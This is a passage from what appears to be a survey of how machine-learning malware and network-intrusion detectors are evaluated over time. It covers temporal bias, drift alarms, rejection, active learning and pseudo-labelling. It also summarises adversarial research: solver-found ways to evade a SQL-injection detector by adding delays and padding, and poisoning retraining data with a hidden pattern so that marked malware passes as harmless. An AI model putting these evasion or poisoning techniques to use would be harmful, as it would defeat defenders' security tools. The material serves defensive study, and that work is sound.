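Flood and colleagues define robustness with rules about traffic instead of distance in feature space. Their port-scan rule covers two scans that are far apart as long as both are fast and have packets of the usual sizes. When they applied BARS to their verified flood detector, it did not calculate meaningful regions. Most of the noise pushed features below zero, and after they reset those values to the valid range, the noise no longer changed the verdict. The radii came out well above 1, although every feature lies between 0 and 1. Flood and colleagues developed a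 rival approach and tested BARS on only one detector here, and they accept that it works as intended in more general settings. But the failure illustrates their point that the limits of real traffic are hard to express as a distance.

An attacker can still send traffic outside the region that a rule describes, and how much this matters depends on what the attacker gives up by doing so. Slowing down to escape a rule about rapid connections weakens a flood and delays password guessing, but it does little to hinder some attacks, such as stealing a database through SQL injection, because the attacker still gets the data. Flood and colleagues used Marabou to search for ways to evade an ordinarily trained network that detected SQL injection. They allowed only changes an attacker could make, such as longer delays, extra padding and a few harmless flags. Delays worked best by far, padding had to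 be much larger to succeed, and changing the flags alone never worked.

The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop and produced lists of features rather than packets. In the thesis, Flood describes PackGen, a tool that turns such lists back into traffic. It can reuse the packets' original contents or fill them with random data, but an attack with random contents would no longer do anything.

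Rule-based proofs also raise the question of why the network is needed, since experts who can describe fast port scans precisely enough for a solver could give Snort the same description and skip the training. Flood and colleagues reply that their rules describe only part of an attack and that the network learns the rest from data. Their results on password guessing partly support this, since the network detected attacks that its training rules did not describe. However, they did not compare the network with a detector that only flags short gaps between connections, which might have done nearly as well.

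## Testing detectors in time order

A proof of robustness holds as long as the model doesn't change, but next year's attacks may fall outside the rule the proof covers. To test how well a detector handles change, researchers train it on older data and test it on newer data. Many papers on malware detection skipped this step, and *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much that had inflated the results.

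### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers usually tested detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided their apps at random into ten parts, trained the detector on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. But malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family first appears in June 2016, a random split puts some of its members in the training data, and the detector easily recognises the others. A company that trained its detector in 2015 would have had no examples of that family.

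Pendlebury and colleagues call this temporal bias. They use "spatial bias" to mean an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless items, and they propose three rules to prevent both.

1. All the training data are older than all the test data.
2. In each test period, the malicious and harmless items come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches its share in real use.

The second rule keeps a model from separating malicious and harmless samples by their age. If the malicious apps date from 2013 and the harmless ones from 2016, a model can tell them apart by looking for functions that Android added between those years. Traffic data can have the same flaw. El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that CIC-IDS2017 unrealistically separates its attacks from its harmless traffic in time.

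The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 true alerts and 5 false ones, and F1 rises to 0.89 although the detector hasn't changed. Estimates of malware's share of Android apps range from 6% to 19%, and the team chose 10%.

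### Two published detectors tested again

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In the realistic test, they trained two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the following two years. MaMaDroid is a random forest that examines which functions in an app call which others. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and test data.

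| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid had scored an F1 of up to 0.99 in its original evaluation, where 86% of the apps were malicious. A share of malware that high can hide the effect of time almost completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and test data but kept the time order, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. Both scores are close to the 0.95 that a detector would have scored by flagging every app.

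MaMaDroid failed in the realistic test mainly because it missed malware. Over the two years, it missed 5,689 malicious apps and wrongly flagged only 274 harmless ones.

### Area under time

To compare detectors as they age, Pendlebury and colleagues plot a score for each month and take the area under the resulting line. For N periods with scores f₁ to f_N, the area under time is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2,

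where k runs from 1 to N − 1. Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores. With scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive periods, the three terms are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. They add up to 2.25, and dividing by 3 gives 0.75. A perfect detector that never aged would score 1.

Detectors that age in very different ways can have the same area.

| Detector | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | AUT |
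|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A company that can replace its model after two periods should choose A, but one that has to keep the same model for years would be better off with B, which outperforms A from the third period on. C would leave its owner exposed in the second period, and the owner could not have predicted this from the first period's results.

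Something similar happened in the real test. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64, but DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months. The extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), points out that researchers can also compute the area over a shorter window, such as the next three months, which is more useful for anyone who retrains often.

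The AUT also has the weaknesses of the score it is calculated from. The third rule fixes the share of malware in the test data but not in the training data, so Pendlebury and colleagues tried raising the share in DREBIN's training data from 10% to 50%. The AUT improved from 0.58 to 0.64. Missed malware fell from 3,851 apps to 1,793, but false alerts rose from 965 to 3,728, so many security teams would prefer the version with the lower AUT.

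Recent research uses the same rules and formula. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a detector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising wrong ones. They tested it on two sets of apps, from 2014–2018 and 2021–2023, training on the first year of each. With DREBIN's features and no updates, the detector's AUT was 0.58 on the older set and 0.61 on the newer one. It beat the best of three comparison models by about five points on the older apps but lost by about four on the newer ones, so a ranking from one period may not hold in the next.

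### Twelve years of Android malware

Two newer benchmarks cover 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which their source archive has too few usable apps. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected just over a million apps and trained four models on those from 2013 and 2014. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected 858,859 apps and trained six models on those from 2013 alone. Both call 2016–2017 the near test and 2018–2025 the far test. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the models, all of which use features extracted without running the app.

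| Benchmark | Model | 2013–2014 | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | LightGBM | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
| LAMDA | Neural network | 0.972 | 0.566 | 0.476 |
| LAMDA | Support vector machine | 0.950 | 0.529 | 0.419 |
| McNdroid | LightGBM | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| McNdroid | Neural network | 0.906 | 0.431 | 0.282 |
| McNdroid | Support vector machine | 0.900 | 0.439 | 0.333 |

LAMDA's first column makes the detectors look slightly better than they are. Haque and colleagues set aside the last month of each training year for that test, so the models had already been trained on apps from most of 2014 when they classified apps from December 2013. In McNdroid, the first test year, 2014, comes entirely after the training year.

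As in Pendlebury and colleagues' test, the detectors mostly failed by missing malware. LightGBM's detection rate in LAMDA fell from 98% to 49% in the near years and 36% in the far years, while its false-positive rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time. But when Kamol and colleagues compared each year's features with those of 2013, the harmless apps had changed more than the malware. The false-positive rate could still fall if the models treat most unfamiliar apps as harmless. They would then classify new harmless apps correctly, however much those apps had changed, but miss new malware.

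Kamol and colleagues also recorded each app's behaviour in an isolated environment and mapped which of its functions call which. Combining these kinds of evidence seems to help in the far years, where LightGBM's F1 rose from 0.357 to 0.479. But 0.479 is the score of the best of five combinations, which the team picked separately for each model and test period after seeing the results. An operator in 2013 would not have known which one to choose. The other four scored between 0.319 and 0.454, and the lowest was worse than using one kind of feature alone.

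### Why decay is not steady

In LAMDA, scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The spread in the published figures implies that LightGBM missed less than a third of the malware in 2016 and more than two-thirds in 2017.

Malware families help explain this. Kamol and colleagues count the apps per year in the ten largest families in McNdroid, which comes from the same archive. Nine were well established in 2013, but the tenth, dnotua, had only two apps that year. The table shows their shares of each year's malware, calculated from those counts.

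| Year | Nine families established by 2013 | dnotua |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 73% | <0.1% |
| 2014 | 74% | <0.1% |
| 2016 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2017 | 10% | 18% |
| 2018 | 6% | 15% |
| 2019 | 24% | 1% |
| 2020 | 12% | 1% |

A detector's age matters less than how closely current malware resembles its training data. A detector trained on data from 2013 would have seen examples of the families behind most of the malware in 2016, but only a small part of it in 2017. In 2019, some of the old families returned and the dnotua family nearly vanished, so that year's malware was easier for the same detector to identify.

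However, part of the recovery may not be real. Both benchmarks appear to date an app by its submission date rather than its build date, so an old app submitted late would look like a returning family. Pendlebury and colleagues instead used a date stored in the app's code, and checked it against the date of first submission for 25,000 apps.

The late drop is partly due to the scarcity of malware in the later data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps to expose models to a wide variety of malware, but they could find only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. The share of malware therefore falls from 51% in 2013 to 0.05% in 2025, which is too high in 2013 and too low in 2025 to satisfy the third rule. LAMDA has 44,640 harmless apps from 2025. At a false-positive rate of 1.3%, a detector would wrongly flag about 580 of them, so its F1 would be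 only 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious apps.

LightGBM's average AUROC, however, which does not depend on the share of malware, was slightly higher in the far years than in the near years, at 0.78 against 0.74 in LAMDA and 0.84 against 0.82 in McNdroid. The model therefore ranked malware above harmless apps about as well as it had in the near years. In LAMDA, its detection rate and false-positive rate both fell, probably because the scores of both kinds of app drifted down while the threshold stayed fixed. If so, a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware but raised more false alerts.

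### A decade of network traffic

Traffic recorded over a long period is much harder to find. Zaro's time-ordered test on CIC-IDS2017 covered five days, and most other staged datasets are just as short. For *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) searched many datasets for traffic that changed naturally over a long period and found only one suitable. It contains traffic from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University, recorded from November 2006 to December 2015. A honeypot is a decoy machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so nearly everything that reaches it is suspect.

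The team trained 11 anomaly detectors on traffic from 2006–2010, then tested them on other traffic from those years, on traffic from 2011–2013 (near) and on traffic from 2014–2015 (far). One of the best, deepSVDD, is a neural network that learns to map normal traffic into a small region and flags whatever lands outside it. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the training years, 0.87 on the near years and 0.35 on the far years. On the far years it did worse than guessing, because it usually ranked attacks as more normal than harmless traffic.

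Dragoi and colleagues trace this partly to DNS traffic, the look-ups that turn names such as a website's into numerical addresses. Its share of connections rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Harmless traffic became very different from what the detectors had been trained on, while newer attacks came to resemble the old harmless traffic. One of their models had been getting gradually worse at recognising harmless traffic until 2014, when it deteriorated so abruptly that a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

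About 90% of the connections in this dataset count as attacks, and a decoy's "normal" traffic differs from an office's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an anomaly detector can become worse than useless, but it is a poor basis for estimating how soon that would happen in a company.

*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses ordinary internet traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, with about three million flows from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021. A random forest trained and tested on the same month had an AUROC of 0.90 or slightly higher each time, compared with 0.9999 on CIC-IDS2017. On the 2021 traffic, the random forest trained on 2011 scored 0.61, and the one apparently trained on 2016 scored 0.55. (The paper's text gives the second training year as 2021, but the model trained on that year scored 0.90.) A neural network that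 combines convolutional and recurrent layers dropped less, from 0.89 when trained on 2021 to 0.79 when trained on 2011.

The random forest was therefore better on fresh data but worse on old data. Reversals like this may help explain why published comparisons disagree about which model is best. Le (2026) describes three such comparisons in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*. In one, random forests beat neural networks, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%, while in the other two, different kinds of neural network came first. Le argues that the differences come more from how researchers designed the tests than from the algorithms.

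Adding old data to the training set did not reliably help either. The neural network did slightly better when Schraven and colleagues added an earlier month to the 2021 data, but worse when they trained it on all three.

MAWIFlow's main weakness is its labels, which come from four older anomaly detectors, each run with three settings, and a program that combines their alarms. Schraven and colleagues count every flow with any alarm as an attack, even those in the mildest category, which the combining program had judged not to be anomalies. Their published scores imply that between 56% and 74% of the flows are labelled as attacks, far more than on any normal network. The scores also imply that the random forest trained on 2021 data wrongly flagged about a third of that year's harmless flows. Even before ageing, then, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 was far from usable. The labelling detectors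 may also behave differently on 2021 traffic than on 2011 traffic, which would look like drift in the attacks.

### Decay in traffic and in malware

AUROC is the one measure that all four long-span tests report.

| Data | Model | Same period | Near or 5 years | Far or 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA (apps) | LightGBM | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| McNdroid (apps) | LightGBM | 0.984 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
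| AnoShift (traffic) | deepSVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| AnoShift (traffic) | Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| MAWIFlow (traffic) | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MAWIFlow (traffic) | Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.892 | – | 0.79 |

The malware detectors' performance fell sharply within three years and then roughly levelled off. The traffic detectors performed less well to begin with, and several ended up close to random guessing or below it. The types of error may also differ. Old malware detectors missed new malware but seldom flagged harmless apps. In the Kyoto data, harmless traffic became unrecognisable to the detectors, which would cause many false alerts on a working network.

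The AnoShift detectors learned without labels, while the Android models learned from labelled examples of malware, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence that traffic changes faster than malware. Each traffic dataset also comes from a single place, where one new service can change a third of the connections in a year. The Android archive pools apps from many markets, which smooths out local changes. A company running a detector on its own network would be in a position more like Kyoto's.

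### The limits of replaying the past

Each of these tests covers only one stretch of history. A detector that did well in 2017 coped with the rise of dnotua, but the next change may be of a different kind, as the jump in DNS traffic was. Repeating the test from a few different starting years would expose the detector to a wider range of changes, though even twelve years of data contain only a handful of big shifts.

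The training labels also rely on information from after the training period. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at 2016 because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. That makes the test labels more trustworthy, but it also means their detectors learned from settled verdicts on apps from late 2014. A company training a detector at the end of that year would have had only early verdicts on those apps, so its detector would probably have started out worse.

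All three Android datasets use the same antivirus labelling rule as Pierazzi and colleagues, so they leave out apps that only one to three engines flag. Those apps make up about 13% of the archive the datasets are drawn from and probably include many of the hardest cases. Malware that no engine flags is labelled harmless, so a detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

The attackers in the data were also not responding to the detector under test. Malware authors in 2015 and 2016 had reason to get past antivirus products and app-store checks, but hardly any reason to get past a research copy of DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues built apps that evaded DREBIN without any help from drift. Pendlebury and colleagues describe these attacks as an artificial worst case of concept drift, and argue that researchers should fix the biases in ordinary tests before evaluating defences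 against such attacks. The rate of decay measured on archived apps may be a fair forecast for a detector that few people use. But malware authors have a reason to study a detector installed on millions of phones, so its performance could fall much faster.

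## Drift alarms, rejection and retraining

A company can run a failing detector for months without noticing. In LAMDA, LightGBM came to miss most of the malware, but it also raised false alarms less often. A security team that reviewed only the alerts would have seen fewer of them. To find the missed malware, it would have had to examine files that the detector had passed as harmless.

No company can examine every file by hand. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that Google's app store receives up to 10,000 apps a day and that an average company can manually examine about 80 files a day. Researchers have therefore looked in unlabelled data for signs that a detector may be failing. A drift alarm warns that recent data no longer resemble the training data. With rejection, the detector does not classify an unfamiliar file and instead passes it to a person.

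### Transcend and the p-value

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed a four-step method for checking each verdict by comparing the new file with files whose labels are known (the calibration samples).

1. Give every calibration sample a strangeness score, which says how badly it fits its own class. For a linear model such as DREBIN, the samples closest to the decision boundary are the strangest.
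2. Let the model classify the new file, and score the file in the same way.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of calibration samples in the predicted class that are at least as strange as the new file.
4. Reject the verdict if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

Suppose the model classifies an app as harmless, and 4 of the 200 harmless calibration apps are at least as strange. Then p = 4/200 = 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 rejects the verdict. Even without drift, the same threshold would unnecessarily reject the verdicts on about 5% of harmless apps.

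Many models already produce a probability for each class, but these probabilities must add up to 1, so a file that resembles no known class can still get a high probability for one of them. Jordaney (2019) demonstrated this in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* by leaving one family, Tracur, out of the training data for a model that sorts Windows malware into families. The model assigned most of the Tracur files to the Vundo family, and some of its probabilities were above 0.5. The p-values, however, were close to zero for all seven families in the training data.

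The main test used DREBIN, trained on apps from 2010–2012. Jordaney tested it on 9,000 apps, half of them malicious, from a second collection that runs to 2014.

| | All apps | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malware called harmless | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| Harmless apps called harmless | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2 | 2 | 0 |
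| Detection rate | 36% | 76% | 0% |

The detection rate on accepted apps more than doubled, but the detector found no more malware than before. The rate rose because 2,386 malicious apps that the detector had missed moved into the analysts' queue. That is still valuable, since 91% of the queue was malware, but analysts had to examine 29% of all the apps. If only 10% of the apps had been malicious and the rejection rates had stayed the same, about half of the queue would have been malware.

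Jordaney then added the rejected apps to the training data with correct labels. On another 9,000 apps, the retrained detector caught 94% of the malware, while false alarms rose from 2 to 87 among 4,500 harmless apps. At 80 files a day, labelling the 2,627 rejected apps would take about a month.

### Transcendent over five years

In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) found two problems with this work. It joined two separate collections, which made the change in malware unusually abrupt and so easier to detect. Its method also had to retrain the model once for every training sample, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

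Transcendent, the replacement for Transcend, has three versions that need less computation than the original. One approximates the original by leaving out a tenth of the training data at a time. Another trains on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest. The third, the cross-conformal version, makes ten such splits and accepts a verdict only if most of the ten resulting models accept it.

DREBIN was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, with about 10% malware. The rejection thresholds were set to give the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table shows the area under time for F1, which summarizes F1 across the test period.

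| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate original | 0.48 | 0.83 | 46 |
| Single split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 12 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 37 |

Rejecting apps based on the model's own probabilities helped far less. This method's best result was 0.53, and with a single split it did slightly worse than rejecting nothing.

Rejections averaged 26 a day and rose each year. Barbero and colleagues equate 15% of their data with about 20 apps a day, so 26 is roughly a fifth of the daily total. That is well within a capacity of 80, but only because the dataset has about 140 apps a day. At the same rejection rate, a store that received 10,000 apps a day would have to examine about 2,000.

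Barbero and colleagues also report that, in two of the versions, the rejected apps had an F1 of zero in every month, and conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of them. The score shows only that the detector would have caught none of the rejected malware, because F1 ignores harmless apps that are classified correctly. The 241 harmless apps in Jordaney's table were classified correctly, yet the rejected column there also has an F1 of zero. In the five-year test, a fifth of the apps were rejected and only a tenth were malicious, so at least half of the rejected apps must have been harmless.

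### CADE and its re-test

CADE, published in 2021, detects drift by finding samples that are far from every known class. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) explain how it works in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Its autoencoder compresses each sample into a short list of numbers before rebuilding it. Training also pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, so each class forms a cluster. CADE measures how far a new sample is from each cluster's centre, and flags it as drifting if even the nearest is far away.

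Measuring distance from the nearest centre can give a different result from a p-value based on the decision boundary. For example, the compressed samples might lie on a line, with harmless files around 0, malware around 10 and the boundary at 5. A new file at −9 is 9 units from the nearest centre, so CADE flags it. But it is 14 units from the boundary, further than any ordinary harmless file, so its p-value is close to 1 and Transcend would accept it as harmless.

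CADE's developers tested it partly on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using one day of harmless traffic and three attacks: SSH password guessing, the Hulk denial-of-service attack, and infiltration. They trained it on the harmless traffic and two of the attacks, and it had to recognise the third as new. However, they left the timestamp in the data, which can reveal attacks that ran in short periods, as these did.

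Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without timestamps, on both the original data and the corrected version. The table gives F1 scores.

| Unseen attack | Original data, timestamps | Corrected data, timestamps | Original data, no timestamps | Corrected data, no timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
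| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

They describe performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original one, but that is true only of password guessing, where CADE failed completely once both flaws were removed. On the other two attacks, CADE scored above 0.99 with corrected data and no timestamps. It did badly on infiltration only when the timestamps were missing and the labels were still wrong, which suggests that the wrong labels caused much of that drop.

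The good scores also call for caution, because a single network setting identifies Hulk almost perfectly in this dataset. In the re-test, CADE clearly failed on one attack, succeeded on an easy one, and succeeded on a third with a result that may or may not carry over to other networks.

### Alarms for a whole network

Anomaly detectors that learn only from normal activity raise false alarms when normal activity changes. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this change "normality shift". Its system, OWAD, detects the shift without labels by looking for changes in the distribution of the data, then explains the shift and adapts the model.

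If the share of a network's flows with an anomaly score above 0.9 rises from 1% in January to 6% in June, the increase suggests that the network has changed. A shift across thousands of flows is stronger evidence of this than one high score. The increase could also mean that an attack has begun, so someone should examine a sample of the flows before the model learns to treat the new traffic as normal.

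*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* reports tests of a method called OWAD on three security applications, using data collected over long periods. OWAD adapted better than earlier methods and needed less labelling. The team, which included staff of the electricity company State Grid Shanghai, also carried out an initial deployment on a security system for SCADA, the software that supervises industrial equipment. An early deployment can show that a method works with live data, but a serious shift in that data may not happen while it is running.

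Alarms that use no labels would also miss a change in the relation between features and labels if the distribution of the features stayed the same. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out this kind of concept shift in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*.

Where the features do change, an alarm can save a lot of retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only after an alarm. Its 400 experiments covered four types of model, 20 combinations of malware families and three alarms.

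The study's best alarm draws a boundary around most of the existing data and tracks the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside. If 50 of 1,000 samples fall outside in one period and 200 of 1,000 in a later one, the ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25 and the alarm sounds. Retraining after alarms gave much higher accuracy than never retraining and only slightly lower accuracy than regular retraining, with substantially fewer models to retrain. An operator would still need labels for each retraining.

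Michel and colleagues object that any policy of this kind always acts late, because the attacker chooses when to change and the defender can only respond. They propose choosing features that stay stable over time, such as measures of which machines connect to which. In one test on UGR16, a dataset of internet-access traffic, their selected features ended with a score of 0.60 on their measure of lasting performance, compared with 0.38 for ordinary flow features. Stable features slow the decline, but at a score of 0.60, drift alarms are still needed.

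### Spending a labelling budget

In active learning, analysts label the samples expected to improve the model most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. The model is then retrained on these samples. Alam and colleagues cite research in which careful selection cut labelling costs by a factor of up to eight.

McFadden and colleagues measured how much each extra label improved detection. They gave three ordinary detectors and DRMD, their reinforcement-learning detector, the same number of labels each month, again using the older (2014–2018) and newer (2021–2023) apps. The table shows the area under time for F1, with DREBIN's features and no rejection.

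| Labels a month | DRMD, older apps | Best ordinary detector, older apps | DRMD, newer apps | Best ordinary detector, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The first 50 labels a month improved DRMD by 11 to 13 points, and the next 350 added only 2 to 5. Fifty labels take less than a day at the estimated capacity, so a company that never retrains saves little labour and detects much less. The choice of detector mattered less than those first 50 labels, except on the older apps, where an ordinary detector gained much more than DRMD from 400 labels.

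Using analysts' time for retraining also raised scores more than using it for rejection. On the older apps, withholding the 400 least certain verdicts each month without retraining raised DRMD's score from 0.58 to 0.63, while retraining on 400 labels raised it to 0.73. The gap was smaller on the newer apps, where rejection scored 0.75 and retraining 0.77. The weak result for rejection on the older apps fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to drift.

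### A detector that learns when to ask

DRMD can also learn when to reject an app. It classifies each app as harmless or malicious, or rejects it. Analysts label the rejected apps, which can then be added to the training data, so rejection doubles as a way to select apps for labeling.

The rewards determine how often the detector rejects an app instead of classifying it. Verdicts on malware count ten times as much as verdicts on harmless apps because malware makes up about a tenth of the data. Verdicts on more recent training apps also count for more. These are the rewards for the first months of the training data, excluding a small fixed penalty for each rejection:

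| Action | Malware | Harmless app |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | +5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejection when the verdict would have been wrong | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Rejection when the verdict would have been correct | −50 | −5 |

A rejection is therefore worthwhile only when the detector is very likely to be wrong. For malware, a guess breaks even when it has a 50% chance of being right, but a rejection at that point would lose almost 25 points on average. When McFadden and colleagues let DRMD reject samples but didn't reward good rejections, it never rejected any.

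With these rewards, one version rejected 53 of the newer apps a month, and its score rose from 0.61 to 0.67. It rejected 242 of the older apps a month, and its score rose by only three points. With a much smaller set of features, it rejected around 600 apps a month on both datasets.

DRMD did worse when its only new training data were the apps it had rejected. It then rejected just seven or eight apps a month, which left little to train on, and it scored 0.59 on the older apps and 0.63 on the newer ones. Adding a fixed budget of 400 labels a month raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.79, but on the older apps the best ordinary detector with the same budgets was still seven points better. A policy that learns when to request labels can evidently request too few, and a fixed minimum number of labels is a simple safeguard.

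### Training on the model's own verdicts

Pseudo-labelling avoids waiting for analysts to label data by treating the model's confident predictions as correct labels. Whether this works depends on how quickly the data change.

Suppose one feature separates harmless files, at 2, from malware, at 8, and the model's boundary is halfway between them, at 5. Each month both groups move up by 1. After the first month the files are at 3 and 9, so the old boundary still labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 6. After four months the files are at 6 and 12 and the boundary is at 9. The model still classifies every file correctly, although the retraining used no true labels, whereas the original boundary would have flagged every harmless file.

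If the files shift abruptly by 4, the harmless ones land at 6, above the old boundary of 5. The model labels them as malware, retrains on those labels and becomes more confident in its mistake. Researchers call this self-poisoning. Abrupt changes occur in practice, such as the jump in DNS traffic in the Kyoto data.

DroidEvolver, an earlier Android detector, had the same problem on real apps. It combines five linear models and updates them with their own joint verdicts. When Barbero and colleagues tested it over two years, its performance was mediocre but stable for 20 months, then deteriorated in the last four as bad labels led to more bad labels. Its check for drifting apps also rejected more correct verdicts than it kept, probably because it compared new apps with too small a sample of old ones.

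ADAPT, from Alam and colleagues, is designed to prevent this. It retrains the model every month on the original labelled data as well as the new pseudo-labelled data. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, because models lose confidence faster on malware and a single high threshold would select mostly harmless files. It also adds altered copies of the training samples and blends of two samples. For example, a blend of 70% malware and 30% harmless file gets a label of 0.7, which discourages overconfident predictions.

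Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on five datasets: two of Android apps, two of Windows programs and one of PDF files. They report that it consistently beat other methods that learn from unlabelled data. Combined with active learning, it also improved on the best earlier Android results with the same number of labels. Their theoretical argument assumes gradual change, so ADAPT is best suited to the period before true labels arrive and can't replace those labels when a new malware family suddenly takes over.

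### Attackers who feed the update

Attackers can also exploit self-training. If malware evades detection because a self-training model classifies it as harmless with high confidence, the model may then add it to its training data as an example of a harmless file.

Having people check the labels removes that risk, but an attacker can still influence which files enter the training data. Yang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to services that share samples with security companies. Analysts correctly label the programs harmless, but the retrained model may learn that the pattern is a sign of a harmless program. The attacker can then add the pattern to malware. A company that retrains on the most unfamiliar files could select these programs because the pattern makes them look odd.

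Yang and colleagues tested this attack and ordinary evasion on Windows programs and Android apps. The attacker knew a random 10% of the training data and built surrogate models from it. The defender examined the 500 most unfamiliar files in a later month, which was 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. To succeed, an altered malware sample had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

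Stronger attacks could be less effective against CADE. Larger changes to malware made the classifier more likely to call it harmless, but past a certain size they also moved it far enough from the harmless cluster for CADE to flag it. Adding more poisoned programs could also reduce the attacker's success. CADE's autoencoder has to reconstruct each poisoned program accurately, and there was too little room near the centre of the harmless cluster to keep them all distinct. It therefore moved programs with the attacker's pattern further out, where malware with the same pattern looked unfamiliar to CADE.

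Transcendent did not have this protection, and large changes worked well against it because malware pushed deep into the harmless side of the boundary, like the file at −9, looked typical. An attacker who knew which method the defender used could choose the size of the change accordingly.

The experiment altered lists of features and did not build working programs. On the Windows data, though, it changed only the 17 of 2,381 features that an attacker could increase without breaking the file. The poisoning test also assumed that the attacker's files were the only new training data, which makes poisoning easier than it would be among thousands of genuine samples.

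### How to validate an alarm

Tests of a drift alarm have to include periods when nothing important changed, because an alarm that sounds every week will catch every shift. Michel and colleagues quote a formal definition that calls a drift detector valid if, given enough data, it sounds more often on drifting data than on stable data. An operator needs much more than that, since an alarm that sounds in 10% of stable weeks and 11% of weeks with drift could meet the definition.

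False alarms also affect any comparison of speed. Suppose alarm A sounds two weeks after detection starts to fall and alarm B sounds after five, but A also sounds in 8 of 40 weeks without drift and B in one. Raising A's threshold until it sounds in just one of those 40 weeks might increase its delay to six weeks, which would make B the better alarm.

Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, describe a protocol for testing drift alarms on Windows malware. They measure delay in weeks from the start of a significant drop in performance to the alarm, and compare alarms at the same false-alarm rate. The baseline is a simple trigger that retrains the detector when measured performance falls. They fix every threshold before the test begins so that researchers can't choose the one that happened to work. If labels arrive six weeks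 late in practice, the simple trigger should also receive them six weeks late in the test, or the test will underrate the drift alarm.

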